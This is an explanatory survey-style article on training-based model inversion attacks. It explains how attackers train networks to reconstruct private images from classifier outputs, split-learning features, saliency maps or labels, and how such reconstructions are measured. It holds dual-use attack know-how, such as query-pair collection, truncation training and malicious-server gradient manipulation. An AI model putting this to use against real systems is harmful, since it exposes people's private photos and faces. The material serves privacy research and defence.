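# Training-based model inversion: learning to reconstruct inputs from predictions and intermediate features

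## What these attacks recover, from what, and by whom

Training-based model inversion is a privacy attack in which the attacker trains a neural network to estimate another network's inputs from what that network produces. Depending on the attack, the attacker's network works from the list of class probabilities that a classifier returns (its prediction vector), the activations at one of the classifier's inner layers, the embedding of a text, or the change that a round of training makes to a model's weights.

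A phone that is too weak to run a large image classifier can run the first few layers on a photograph and send their activations, the intermediate features, to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and returns a label. Although the photograph never leaves the phone, whoever operates the server can rebuild it from the features. Ren, He and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *What Your Features Reveal* on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They passed 4,096 photographs through its early layers and trained an inversion network to reconstruct the photographs from the resulting features. The network then reconstructed 1,000 other photographs from their features, using a single pass for each. The reconstructions were close enough to the originals that ResNet-50 labeled 71.3% of them correctly.

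### Learning an inverse, or searching for the input

Write $f$ for the target model, the network whose outputs the attacker wants to turn back into inputs. In the phone example $f$ consists of the layers on the phone; for someone attacking a complete classifier it is the whole classifier. A private input $x$ produces the observation $z = f(x)$, and $z$ is all that the attacker sees of $x$. The attacker also needs auxiliary data: examples $a_1, \dots, a_N$ of its own, usually from the same domain as the private data, such as face photographs if the private images are faces. It obtains $f(a_i)$ for each example and fits an inversion network $G$ by minimising

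$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert G(f(a_i)) - a_i \rVert^2 .$$

This sum includes no private inputs. After training, the attacker uses $G(z)$ as its estimate of $x$. Other distance measures can replace the squared error. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, built such networks to find out what information image features retain. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, adapted the method for an attacker who lacks the model's training data and called it the training-based approach.

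They contrast it with optimisation-based inversion, which trains no inverse at all. For every new target the attacker starts afresh and looks for an image $u$ whose output matches the observed one:

$$\min_u \; \lVert f(u) - z \rVert^2 + \lambda R(u).$$

Here $R$ penalises unnatural-looking images and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. In *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference*, He, Zhang and Lee (2019) used total variation as the penalty, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Their search began from a plain grey image and took 500 gradient steps for features from shallow layers and 5,000 for features from deep ones. Each step needs the gradient of $f$, so the attacker usually has to know the model's weights. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) also describes searches that do not use gradients but need more queries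 to the model.

The search minimizes error between features, so a good solution has features close to $z$, but many images can share nearly the same features, and some of them don't look like real images. Training minimizes error between images, which the attacker can measure only on the auxiliary examples, where the originals are available. For the private target, $f(G(z))$ need not equal $z$.

Trained inverses and searches also differ in computing time. Yang and colleagues quote about 5 milliseconds per image for a forward pass through a trained inverse and about 6 seconds for a search. The first figure comes from Dosovitskiy and Brox, and the second from the search method that Mahendran and Vedaldi introduced in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014), both on graphics processors of the 2010s. The ratio of 1,200 to 1 leaves out the training of $G$, which the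 attacker does only once but which can take a long time. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) spent 56 hours of computing on an A100 processor to train one inversion model, which by default then takes 20 network evaluations per image. An attacker who wants only three photographs may therefore do better with a search, while one who intercepts a steady stream of data has good reason to train an inverse.

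### Three goals under one name

Researchers use "model inversion" for at least three different goals, and success at one is poor evidence of success at another. A face-recognition classifier with one class per person shows how these goals differ.

An attacker may want to recover a particular photograph that a user has just submitted, and tries to do so by inverting the model's output for it. Yang and colleagues call this data reconstruction. The photograph need not have been in the training set, because the information leaks through $z$.

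The attacker may instead want to know what the person behind a class looks like. Using only the model and a class label, without the model's output for any specific photograph, the attacker produces a typical face for that class. Yang and colleagues call this training class inference. A typical face can expose someone's identity even if it matches no existing photograph. The attack can also fail without lowering a classifier's confidence. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, show images that resemble random noise but that a classifier assigns to the intended class with confidence above 0.9.

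The most demanding goal is to recover an actual record from the training set. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) defines model inversion as recovering as much private information about the training data as possible, and Wen and colleagues treat reconstruction of the whole training set as the standard to meet. Wen and colleagues also note the objection that model inversion yields only one representative per class, and their own measurements give it some support. They ran the inversion network of Yang and colleagues against a face classifier trained on 20,000 photographs, produced 20,000 reconstructions, and matched each one to the nearest training photograph of the same class. The matches covered only about 8% of the training set, because many reconstructions clustered around the same few photographs.

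In split learning, the parties train a divided network on private data, so the submitted inputs are training records. Anyone who inverts the features that reach the server therefore recovers training data.

### What the attacker knows and controls

A training-based attack needs pairs of an auxiliary example and the target model's output for it. Attackers differ mainly in how they get these pairs.

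An attacker who can query $f$ can easily collect training pairs by submitting its own images and recording the outputs. It needs neither the weights nor the architecture of $f$, a setting known as black-box access. Perera and colleagues make all their queries before training, so cutting off access after that point does not hinder the attack. An attacker with the weights (white-box access) can run $f$ on its own machine, generate as many pairs as it likes, and also use the search method.

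Knowing only the architecture does not give an attacker training pairs. *Guarding the Middle* (2026) assumes a curious server that knows the architecture of the client's layers and has data similar to the client's, and describes an inversion network that minimises the error on that data. But to compute the error, the server needs the features that the client's layers produce for the server's own images. An attacker who can neither query the model nor read its weights must first find a substitute for these features, usually by training a shadow model, an imitation of $f$ that it can run freely. Knowing the architecture makes the imitation easier to build.

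Wen and colleagues distinguish between auxiliary data from the same distribution as the private set, such as other images of the same person, and data from a similar distribution, such as faces in general. The second kind is easy to get. Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker targeting a face classifier can collect faces from the internet without knowing whose faces the classifier was built for.

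An attacker has the most power when it controls the target model's training. A passive server, also called honest-but-curious, follows the agreed procedure and analyses what it receives. An active server departs from the procedure, as in the feature-space hijacking attack (FSHA), where the server sends back false gradients that make the client's features easier to invert. A dishonest developer can influence an ordinary classifier in a similar way. Yang and colleagues consider one scenario in which the developer trains the classifier and the inversion network together, which pushes the classifier to keep the details needed for reconstruction in its predictions.

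The attacker may be a cloud provider, a developer, or an eavesdropper on the connection between device and server. It may also be a stranger who reads scores that people post for fun. Yang and colleagues give the example of online services that rate a face for beauty or age. The person running the inversion need not be an attacker. Perera and colleagues propose the same technique as a service, for instance to let someone view the scene behind a security camera's alert when the camera has sent only features.

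### Split learning and split inference

Split learning lets the owners of private data train a large network without handing over the data or bearing the full cost of computation. Hospitals that may not share patient records are the usual example. The client, who owns the data, holds the first layers $f$ (the client model), and a server holds the remaining layers $s$. The layer where the network divides is the split point. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, describe a round of training in its simplest form:

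1. The client runs $f$ on a batch of private examples $x$ and sends the features $z = f(x)$ to the server. It sends the labels $y$ along with them. Papers on split learning call these features "smashed data".
2. The server runs its own layers to get the prediction $s(z)$ and computes the loss $L$, which measures how far the prediction is from $y$.
3. The server works backwards through $s$, updates its own weights, and arrives at $\partial L/\partial z$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the features.
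4. The server sends this gradient to the client, which continues the backward pass through $f$ and updates the client model.

Where several clients take part, they go in turn, and each passes the updated weights of $f$ to the next.

Labels, such as diagnoses, can be as sensitive as inputs, so in U-shaped split learning the client keeps the last layers as well as the first. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes the sequence. The server processes $z$ through the middle layers and returns the result. The client then finishes the prediction and computes the loss locally, and the gradients travel the same route in reverse. This hides the labels and the final prediction from the server, but the server still sees $z$.

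Under the protocol, the server cannot query the client model $f$, because only the client chooses its inputs. In the standard design, the server also knows neither the weights nor the architecture of $f$. Pasquini and colleagues note that earlier work took this as protection against ordinary model inversion. They reply that the server can influence what function $f$ becomes, which is better than querying it, because the client updates $f$ with whatever gradient arrives in step 4.

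Split inference, or collaborative inference, applies the same division to a trained network, as on the phone. The client sends features to the server, which returns a prediction. No gradients flow and no weights change, so the server cannot steer the client model. But $f$ stays fixed, whereas in split learning it changes every round, so the input-feature pairs an attacker collects remain valid. Query access is also more plausible, since the model's owner may offer it to the public as a service. The attack recovers a new input rather than a training record. He and colleagues had expected such inputs to be harder to recover because the model's weights contain no information about them, but the server directly receives features that do.

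### Measuring a reconstruction

Most studies report reconstruction error as the mean squared error (MSE). For an image with $n$ pixel values,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 ,$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels, relative to the width $M$ of the pixel range:

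$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\mathrm{MSE}} .$$

A higher PSNR is better, and each increase of 10 dB means a tenfold drop in MSE. For pixels between 0 and 1, $M = 1$, so an MSE of 0.025 gives $M^2/\text{MSE} = 40$ and a PSNR of $10 \log_{10} 40$, or about 16 dB. The typical error per pixel is the square root of the MSE, about 0.16, or 40 steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. The early-layer reconstructions of Ren and colleagues reached 30.0 dB, which means an MSE of 0.001 and an error of about 8 steps.

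MSE values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same pixel range. Many programs scale pixels to run from −1 to 1 rather than 0 to 1, which doubles every difference between two images and quadruples the squared error, so an MSE of 0.025 becomes 0.1. The PSNR stays at 16 dB if $M$ is correctly set to 2, but drops to 10 dB if $M$ is left at 1. Averaging causes a smaller discrepancy. The mean of many images' PSNRs is never lower than the PSNR computed from their mean MSE, and is usually a little higher. For instance, Wen and colleagues list an average MSE of 0.039 and an average PSNR of 14.25 dB, while converting that MSE directly gives 14.1 dB.

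Pixel errors match human judgement badly, since a slight shift of the whole picture costs a great deal and a general blur costs little. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images by their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and their covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)} ,$$

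with small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ to keep the division stable. The average over all windows is 1 for identical images and near 0 for unrelated ones. He and colleagues count anything below 0.3 as unrecognisable.

A low score shows only that one attack failed, not that the features are safe. In *Position Matters*, Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026) studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and compute features for each. An ordinary inversion network rebuilt images from these features with an average SSIM of 0.700. When the device shuffled the patches before sending their features, the average fell to 0.246, below the threshold of He and colleagues. But each patch's features still carried traces of its position, and another network, trained to predict positions from those traces, put most of the patches back in place.

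LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a pretrained vision network and adds up the weighted differences between their activations at several layers. The weights come from human judgements of which images look alike, and a lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS and PSNR can disagree sharply. Perera and colleagues compared their inversion method with an older one on features of the classifier ConvNeXt. The PSNRs were nearly equal, at 20.78 dB for their method and 20.85 dB for the older one, but the LPIPS scores were 0.171 and 0.648. CLIP, a separate vision model, classified 80.6% of their method's reconstructions the same way as the originals, compared with 24.1% of the older method's.

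PSNR alone can badly understate a privacy leak. LPIPS can overstate it, because convincing detail improves the score whether or not the features determined that detail. The model of Perera and colleagues generates the details that the features don't determine, and each random draw gives a different picture for the same features, so at most one of those pictures can be right in every detail.

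## Networks that turn prediction vectors back into images

Inversion networks for images began as a way to study classifiers. The idea had an obvious difficulty, which *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* pointed out in 2014: many images can produce the same output, so there is usually no single inverse for a second network to learn. Dosovitskiy and Brox settled for an average. If $z$ is the output of the classifier $f$, a network that minimises squared error over enough images tends towards

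$$G^*(z) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid f(x) = z\,],$$

the mean of all natural images that give $z$, in which common images count for more than rare ones. The mean is sharp where those images agree and blurred where they differ. If a dog facing left and the same dog facing right gave the same output, the network would return a smear of both. For Dosovitskiy and Brox the blur was useful, because it showed them what the classifier ignores.

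They tested AlexNet, which sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Their inversion network took AlexNet's 1,000 logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, and returned a 128 × 128-pixel colour image. The results were blurry, but the colours were right and large objects were roughly in place.

In one experiment, the hue of a photographed red apple was changed to green and to blue, and the network could still recover each colour from the class scores. Removing the five largest scores did little damage to the reconstruction, because most of the information about the picture was in the small scores of the other classes.

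### Turning the method into an attack

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained on the same images as AlexNet and had every class score. An outsider usually has neither, because the classifier's training images are private and a service may return only its top few classes, omitting the small scores that carry the most information about the picture. Yang and colleagues designed their 2019 attack to work without the original training images or the full set of scores.

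To replace the private images, the attacker collects auxiliary images from a broader distribution $p_a$, such as faces in general. To cope with missing scores, the attacker shortens its own prediction vectors in the same way as the victim's. The function $\mathrm{trunc}_m$ keeps the $m$ largest entries of a vector and sets the rest to zero. In an example that Yang and colleagues give, a classifier with five classes returns the scores 0.6, 0.05, 0.06, 0.2 and 0.09. With $m = 2$, only the first and the fourth survive, and the other three become zero. The surviving scores stay in their places, so the vector still shows which classes they belong to. The attacker queries the classifier with each auxiliary image $a$, truncates the answer, and trains the inversion network $G$ to minimise

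$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim p_a}\big[\lVert G(\mathrm{trunc}_m(f(a))) - a \rVert^2\big].$$

Then it feeds the victim's truncated vector to $G$. An inversion network trained only on complete vectors does badly on truncated ones. Yang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, with the network depending so much on fine details of the full vector that even a modest change to the vector ruins the image.

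They also convert probabilities back into logits before feeding them to $G$. A classifier's last step, the softmax function, turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_k$ into probabilities:

$$f(x)_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log f(x)_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Taking the logarithm therefore recovers every logit up to a shift that is the same for all classes. Yang and colleagues use $z = \log f(x) + c$ and learn the constant $c$ along with $G$. The true shift varies from image to image, so a single constant cannot restore the logits exactly, but $z$ preserves the differences between the classes' logits.

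Their reason is that the softmax squeezes the scores into the range from 0 to 1 and weakens the signal that $G$ has to decode. Suppose a classifier gives two unlikely classes probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.000001. These differ by only about 0.0001, which is hard for a network to detect next to a top score of 0.9, but their logarithms differ by 4.6. The choice of scale matters a good deal if the small scores hold most of the information about the image, as they did for AlexNet.

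### What the reconstructions showed

Yang and colleagues mainly targeted a face classifier that they had trained on FaceScrub. They could still download 48,579 photographs of 530 people from that collection, and they converted these to greyscale images of 64 × 64 pixels. The classifier had four convolutional blocks and correctly identified the person in 85.7% of test photographs. For auxiliary data they used CelebA, another collection of celebrity faces, after removing the 296 people who appear in both. This left 195,727 photographs of 9,881 people.

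A second target was a classifier of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The classifier trained on five of the ten digits, and the inversion network trained on the other five. In a third arrangement, the inversion networks for faces and digits trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of things such as aeroplanes, frogs and trucks.

Given complete prediction vectors, the network trained on CelebA produced recognisable faces of FaceScrub people who were not in its training data. This worked for photographs from the classifier's training set and for new ones. The digit network produced fairly accurate versions of digits missing from its training data, including 5, 6, 7 and 9. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 did poorly, probably because a face classifier's scores for a truck contain little information about the truck.

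In the truncation experiments, Yang and colleagues gave the attacker the top 10, 50 or 100 scores, or all 530. With truncated training, the reconstructed faces were recognisable at every setting. Without it, they were recognisable only when the attacker had most of the scores, and meaningless when it had few.

Giving the network fewer scores also changed what it reconstructed. For a test photograph of a face seen from the side, it produced a frontal view from 10 or 50 scores and needed 100 to show the head turned. A short vector may be enough to reveal who is in a picture but not much else about it. Classifiers with fewer classes had the same effect, since a complete vector of 10 scores holds no more numbers than a longer one truncated to 10.

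Nearly all of this evidence consists of images rather than error figures or identification rates. Yang and colleagues picked the examples at random, which protects against a flattering selection, but a reconstruction is easier to recognise with the original beside it. The experiments show that the attack can work on people outside the auxiliary data, but not how often a stranger could identify someone from a reconstruction.

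### One face for each class

With $m = 1$, the attacker knows only the top class and its score, and the attack becomes training class inference. For each CelebA photograph, Yang and colleagues kept only the top score in the classifier's 530-entry output and set the rest to zero. They didn't need to know the number of classes beforehand, because their queries returned exactly 530 distinct classes. After training, they gave the inversion network a one-hot vector, with a 1 for the target person and zeros elsewhere, and it generated a face.

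These faces had distinct eyes, noses and beards, and they all looked straight ahead, although the private photographs did not. An older search attack by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart produced nothing that looked like a face when run against the same classifier. An inversion network trained without truncation also failed.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction Exposes Your Face*, later found the same failure with a much stronger image generator. They trained it on complete prediction vectors, and it produced very poor faces when given a one-hot vector. They instead fed in the complete vectors of public photographs that the classifier mistakes for the target person, and combined the results. In both cases, the reconstructions seem to fail more because the input is unlike anything the network saw in training than because the network is weak.

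### A developer who trains both networks

For the dishonest developer, who trains the classifier and the inversion network together on the private set $D$, Yang and colleagues set this objective:

$$\min_{f,\,G}\; L_D(f) + \frac{\lambda}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert G(\mathrm{trunc}_m(f(x))) - x \rVert^2 .$$

Here $L_D$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda$ weighs reconstruction against it. An earlier experiment by Dosovitskiy and Brox suggested that the reconstruction term could have a large effect. When they let AlexNet's weights adapt to the reconstruction task, the images improved greatly, so training AlexNet as a classifier must have made its layers discard much of the detail they could have carried.

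Yang and colleagues measured the effect on photographs that neither network had seen. They trained on half of each collection, so the face classifier is less accurate here than before.

| Training arrangement | FaceScrub accuracy | FaceScrub reconstruction error | MNIST accuracy | MNIST reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier first, then inversion network on the same images | 78.3% | 0.1072 | 99.4% | 0.3120 |
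| Both networks together | 76.8% | 0.0085 | 99.2% | 0.0197 |
| Classifier first, then inversion network on the same images plus CelebA | 78.3% | 0.0083 | – | – |

Joint training cut the error to about a thirteenth for faces and a sixteenth for digits. It lowered the classifier's accuracy by 1.5 and 0.2 percentage points, respectively, which a buyer would hardly notice. But adding CelebA to the inversion network's training data (last row) did just as well without changing the classifier, which weakens the case for joint training.

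Most of the error in the first row must therefore come from too narrow a training set, probably because a classifier is more confident about images it trained on. An inversion network trained only on those images learns from prediction vectors unlike the ones it will later receive. The digit figure supports this. An entirely black picture would have a mean squared error of about 0.1 on MNIST, so unless the table uses another scale, an error of 0.3120 means that the separately trained network failed outright. Joint training might improve much less on a separately trained network that worked.

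### Explanations as a second input

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, often a saliency map, which marks the parts of the image that influenced the prediction. *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gave these maps to the inversion network alongside the prediction vector. In the paper's main case, the classifier labels a face with one of six emotions, and the attacker wants to identify the person. The six emotion scores contain little information about identity, and an inversion network that received only the scores produced much the same face for everyone.

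They tried several ways of feeding in the map. The simplest flattens it into a list of numbers and appends it to the scores, which loses the spatial layout. A U-Net does better. It shrinks the map in stages and then enlarges it into the image, with direct links between stages of equal size, so the position of a bright spot in the map carries over to the image. The best design combined the U-Net with the flattened list.

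What the map contains mattered too. Zhao and colleagues ranked four kinds, from the least revealing to the most:

1. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the class score backwards through the network and shares it out among the pixels.
2. A gradient map shows how much the prediction would change if each pixel changed.
3. Grad-CAM marks coarse regions that raised the score of a class. It adds up the activation maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their importance $\alpha_k^c$ for class $c$, and drops negative values: $E^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\big)$.
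4. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient map by the image itself, pixel by pixel.

The last kind leaks most because it is a product of two factors, one of which is the private image. Grad-CAM leaks through its activation maps, which are intermediate features of the private image. It sums these maps, which hides much of the information in each one. The attack grew even stronger when Zhao and colleagues supplied the separate maps instead.

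Zhao and colleagues scored the attack by having a separate face classifier try to identify the person in each reconstruction. On the emotion task, adding a single explanation multiplied its accuracy by up to 33, adding one map for each possible emotion by up to 39, and adding the separate activation maps by up to 42. These factors are large partly because accuracy was so low without explanations. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a 42-fold gain means that the classifier identified at most 2.4% of the people when the reconstructions used scores alone. On CelebA, where the target classifier distinguished 1,000 identities and its scores already revealed a lot about identity, explanations multiplied the accuracy by no more than 2.4. All the target classifiers were small, with two or three convolutional layers for most tasks. They were chosen so that the Grad-CAM maps would keep a usable 16 × 16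 grid, and a deeper network with coarser maps might leak less.

Explanations also improved the attack when the target model provided none. Zhao and colleagues trained their own classifier on the attacker's images and computed its saliency maps. They then trained one network to predict those maps from the target's prediction vector, and a second to reconstruct the image from the vector and the predicted map. This raised accuracy by up to 2.15 times. The predicted map is computed from the prediction vector, so it adds no information about the private photograph. The gain must come from better training, which means the plain inversion network had not used all the information in the vector.

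### Attackers without images

All these attacks need images that resemble the private ones. Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther (2019), in *GAMIN*, dropped that requirement. Their attacker knows only the size of the inputs and outputs and the label it wants to invert. It trains two networks side by side: a shadow model $S$ of the target, and a generator, which turns random noise into images. Each round runs as follows:

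1. The attacker sends the target a batch of pure noise images and a batch of images from the generator, and records the answers.
2. It trains $S$ to reproduce the answers on the noise images. A small, adjustable term pushes the error of $S$ up on the generator's images, so that the two networks compete.
3. It freezes $S$ and trains the generator until $S$ assigns its images to the wanted label.

Each image from the generator is noisy, so Aïvodji and colleagues produce 1,000 of them, filter out patterns that most of them don't share, and take the median. The result approximates the average image of a class, not the inverse of any one prediction. The attacker has to start again for each new label.

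Thirteen people tried to identify MNIST digits from their reconstructions. They were right 55% of the time when the target was a softmax regression with no hidden layers, the simplest model attacked, and 21% of the time when it was the deeper of two convolutional networks. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. An attack took about 320,000 queries on average, or about six hours at 70 milliseconds per query.

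The attacker could tell little from its own measurements about whether an attack had failed. Against the deeper convolutional network, $S$ classified every generated image as the intended digit, but people could rarely read it. Against another target, $S$ imitated the classifier equally well in the attacks on 1 and on 3, yet all 13 people recognised the 3 and only two recognised the 1. The generator had no real pictures from which to learn what a digit looks like. The experiment also used only tiny greyscale images, and it gives no reason to expect that this method would recover faces from a modern network.

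### Attackers who see only the label

Some services return only a class, without scores. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022), the attacker trains a shadow model to estimate the hidden top score, rebuilds a full prediction vector around that estimate, and trains an inversion network on the rebuilt vectors. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) also trains on labels but replaces the decoder with a conditional diffusion model, which generates an image for a given label by starting from noise and removing it step by step.

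*Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer* (2023) uses the target's labels to train shadow models, then attacks those models with methods that need full access to a model's weights. The attack beat the best earlier label-only attack by more than 15% on every benchmark. But Liu and colleagues found that its success fell sharply when they limited the number of queries.

Kahla and Chen (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, search for an image instead of training a network to reconstruct it. They test points on a sphere around the current candidate, note which ones still get the target label, and move the candidate away from the edge of the class towards its centre. They report better results than an earlier attack that had access to the model's prediction scores.

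None of these methods can recover a particular photograph from its label, because the attacker cannot distinguish between two photographs that get the same label. With 530 classes, a label carries at most about nine bits of information. The attacker can, however, build a likeness of the person behind the class from many queries about other images.

### Stronger decoders and newer classifiers

The early reconstructions were blurred, and it was unclear whether the classifiers had discarded the missing detail or the decoders had failed to use it. Dosovitskiy and Brox soon improved on their first networks. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the blur to averaging over all possible images, and adds a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from reconstructions and so penalises blur.

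Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, took this further on two much stronger ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-152 and Inception-V3. They dropped the pixel error altogether. Their generator receives the logits $z$ and some random noise, and its only task is to fool a discriminator of the form

$$D(x, z) = (w_1 + W_2 z)^{\top}\, \Psi(x),$$

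where $\Psi$ is a deep network that summarises the image. The part with $w_1$ judges whether the image looks real, and the part with $W_2 z$ judges whether it fits the logits. A sharp picture that belongs to some other set of logits therefore fails.

The reconstructions kept colour, texture and background but lost objects' precise positions, the number of objects of one kind, and the difference between left and right. Teterwak and colleagues suspect that at least the last of these losses comes from the classifiers' training, in which developers commonly flip and shift images at random so that the classifier learns to ignore such changes. They conclude that the logits had always contained the recovered detail, but earlier decoders were too weak to extract it.

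Four people each compared 64 pairs of reconstructions with the originals and preferred the new method to the 2016 one in 87.5% of cases. The old method scored very slightly better on LPIPS, 0.309 to 0.314, but it trains on a loss much like LPIPS. The same judges found a ResNet-152 trained to withstand adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) easier to invert than an ordinary one, by 76.5% to 23.5%. Making a classifier robust in this way may therefore expose its inputs.

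These results are limited as evidence of a privacy risk because Teterwak and colleagues trained their generator on the classifiers' own training images, which an outsider would not have, and because the reconstructed images were only 64 × 64 pixels.

Liu and colleagues argue that the network of Yang and colleagues has too few convolutional layers to learn how prediction scores relate to facial features. They instead use StyleGAN, a face generator that they train beforehand and then leave unchanged, and train an encoder to translate the logarithm of the prediction vector into StyleGAN's internal code. They tested this method on classifiers of 1,000 CelebA identities, using auxiliary photographs of other people from the same collection. A separate classifier matched their reconstructions to the right person more often than those from the best earlier black-box search, by 8.5, 7.6 and 4.7 percentage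 points on three architectures. The search needed nearly 120,000 queries per person, and the trained network used 99% fewer.

Liu and colleagues, however, try to draw a representative face of a person rather than recover a submitted photograph. Zhou and colleagues describe the same change of goal in their survey, where they list the 2019 attack as recovering an image like the input and the 2020 GAN-based white-box attack as recovering a prototype of the class or person.

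Search also needs fewer queries than it used to. In *From Head to Tail*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a shadow model from a limited number of queries and use it to find good starting points for a gradient-free search on the real target. They report better results than earlier black-box attacks with about 5% of the queries, which removes much of the advantage in query count that a trained inverse had for this goal.

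Methods that recover an image from its own scores now work at higher resolution. *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026) reconstructs 256 × 256 pixel images from 1,000 ImageNet logits, and faces from the logits of 40 attributes such as high cheekbones. It steers a diffusion model towards a realistic image whose logits match. Reconstructed and original faces agreed on 92.3% of the attributes on average. Two unrelated faces would also agree on most of them, because some attributes, such as baldness, are rare, and a face can match all 40 and still belong to someone else. The paper describes each result as one sample from the set of images that fit the logits.

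The early finding that a prediction vector reveals much more than a class has therefore remained true for stronger classifiers and at higher resolution, although the small decoders used to show it are out of date. The attack of Yang and colleagues is still used as a benchmark. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, use its setting to test a defence that alters the released predictions.

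Its method of querying a model and training on the results has spread to face recognition systems that have no fixed list of people. Such a system stores a template for each face, a list of numbers that it compares with the template of anyone requesting access. In *GMoE-FTI* (2026), the attacker submits arbitrary faces to several kinds of template extractor, collects the face-template pairs, and trains a single inversion network for all of them, which should also work on extractors outside the training set. The reconstruction should look like the original person, and its own template must be close enough to the stolen one to pass the system's identity check.

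## What a trained inverse can and cannot recover

Even a perfect inversion network produces blurry images if it is trained on squared error, because it returns the average of the images that fit an observation. A short derivation shows why this average minimizes the expected squared error and how much error remains.

### The average image and the error around it

Take one observation $z$, for which the network must return a single image $c$. Let $m(z) = \mathbb{E}_a[x \mid z]$ be the mean of all images that produce $z$ under the attacker's auxiliary distribution $p_a$. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

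$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[\lVert x - c\rVert^2 \mid z\big] = \mathbb{E}_a\big[\lVert x - m(z)\rVert^2 \mid z\big] + \lVert m(z) - c\rVert^2 .$$

The cross term vanishes because $x - m(z)$ averages to zero. Only the last term depends on $c$, and it is zero when $c = m(z)$, so training pushes the network towards the conditional mean. The other term is the conditional variance, the spread of the images that share $z$. No decoder can remove it, because it receives the same $z$ for all of those images.

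Suppose a private record consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, such as the brightness of two neighbouring pixels. Both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The feature is $z = x_1$. A trained network returns $x_1$ exactly and returns $0.8z$ for $x_2$. The remaining error in $x_2$ has variance $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The guesses for $x_2$ have a variance of only 0.64, compared with 1 for the real values. In an image, this missing variation appears as blur.

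The attacker minimises the error on its own data, but what matters is the error on the private distribution $p$:

$$\mathbb{E}_p\lVert x - G(z)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}_p\lVert x - \mathbb{E}_p[x \mid z]\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}_p\lVert \mathbb{E}_p[x \mid z] - G(z)\rVert^2 .$$

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated in the auxiliary data, the network learns to return 0 for $x_2$, and the error rises from 0.36 to 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. If their correlation there is −0.8, the network returns $-0.8z$ and the error is 2.92, far worse than returning 0. The network still recovers $x_1$ equally well in both cases, because $z$ contains it directly. Unsuitable auxiliary data therefore do the most harm to the parts of the input that the attacker has to infer, as when Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct faces with a network trained on CIFAR-10. Zhou and colleagues make the same point about generative models, which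 help an attacker only to the extent that their training data match the private data.

Suppose the client now adds noise of variance 1, so that $z = x_1 + n$. Half of the variance of $z$ is noise, and the best guesses shrink to $0.5z$ for $x_1$ and $0.4z$ for $x_2$, with errors of 0.5 and 0.68. These figures assume that the attacker trains on noisy features. A network trained on clean features would still return $z$ and $0.8z$, and both errors would be 1. Testing a noisy system against an attacker who has not retrained can therefore greatly overstate how much the noise protects.

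### What the attacker already knew

Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted three older kinds of image feature, which describe edges and textures. They computed these features from greyscale versions of photographs but trained the networks to produce colour images. The colours were often right, especially for sky, sea, grass and trees. Elsewhere, such as on people, the networks left areas grey, and occasionally they chose a wrong colour. The features contained no colour information, so every correct colour came from what the networks had learned from other photographs.

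The guess for $x_2$ also combines the value of $x_1$, which comes from the feature, with the correlation, which comes from the auxiliary data. Measuring how much an attacker gains from $z$ requires comparing the reconstruction with the best guess the same attacker could make without $z$. In the example, that guess is 0 for both numbers, with an error of 1 for each.

| What the attacker has | Error for $x_1$ | Error for $x_2$ | Average |
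|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $z = x_1$, matching auxiliary data | 0 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| $z = x_1$, auxiliary data without the correlation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $z = x_1 + n$, matching auxiliary data | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

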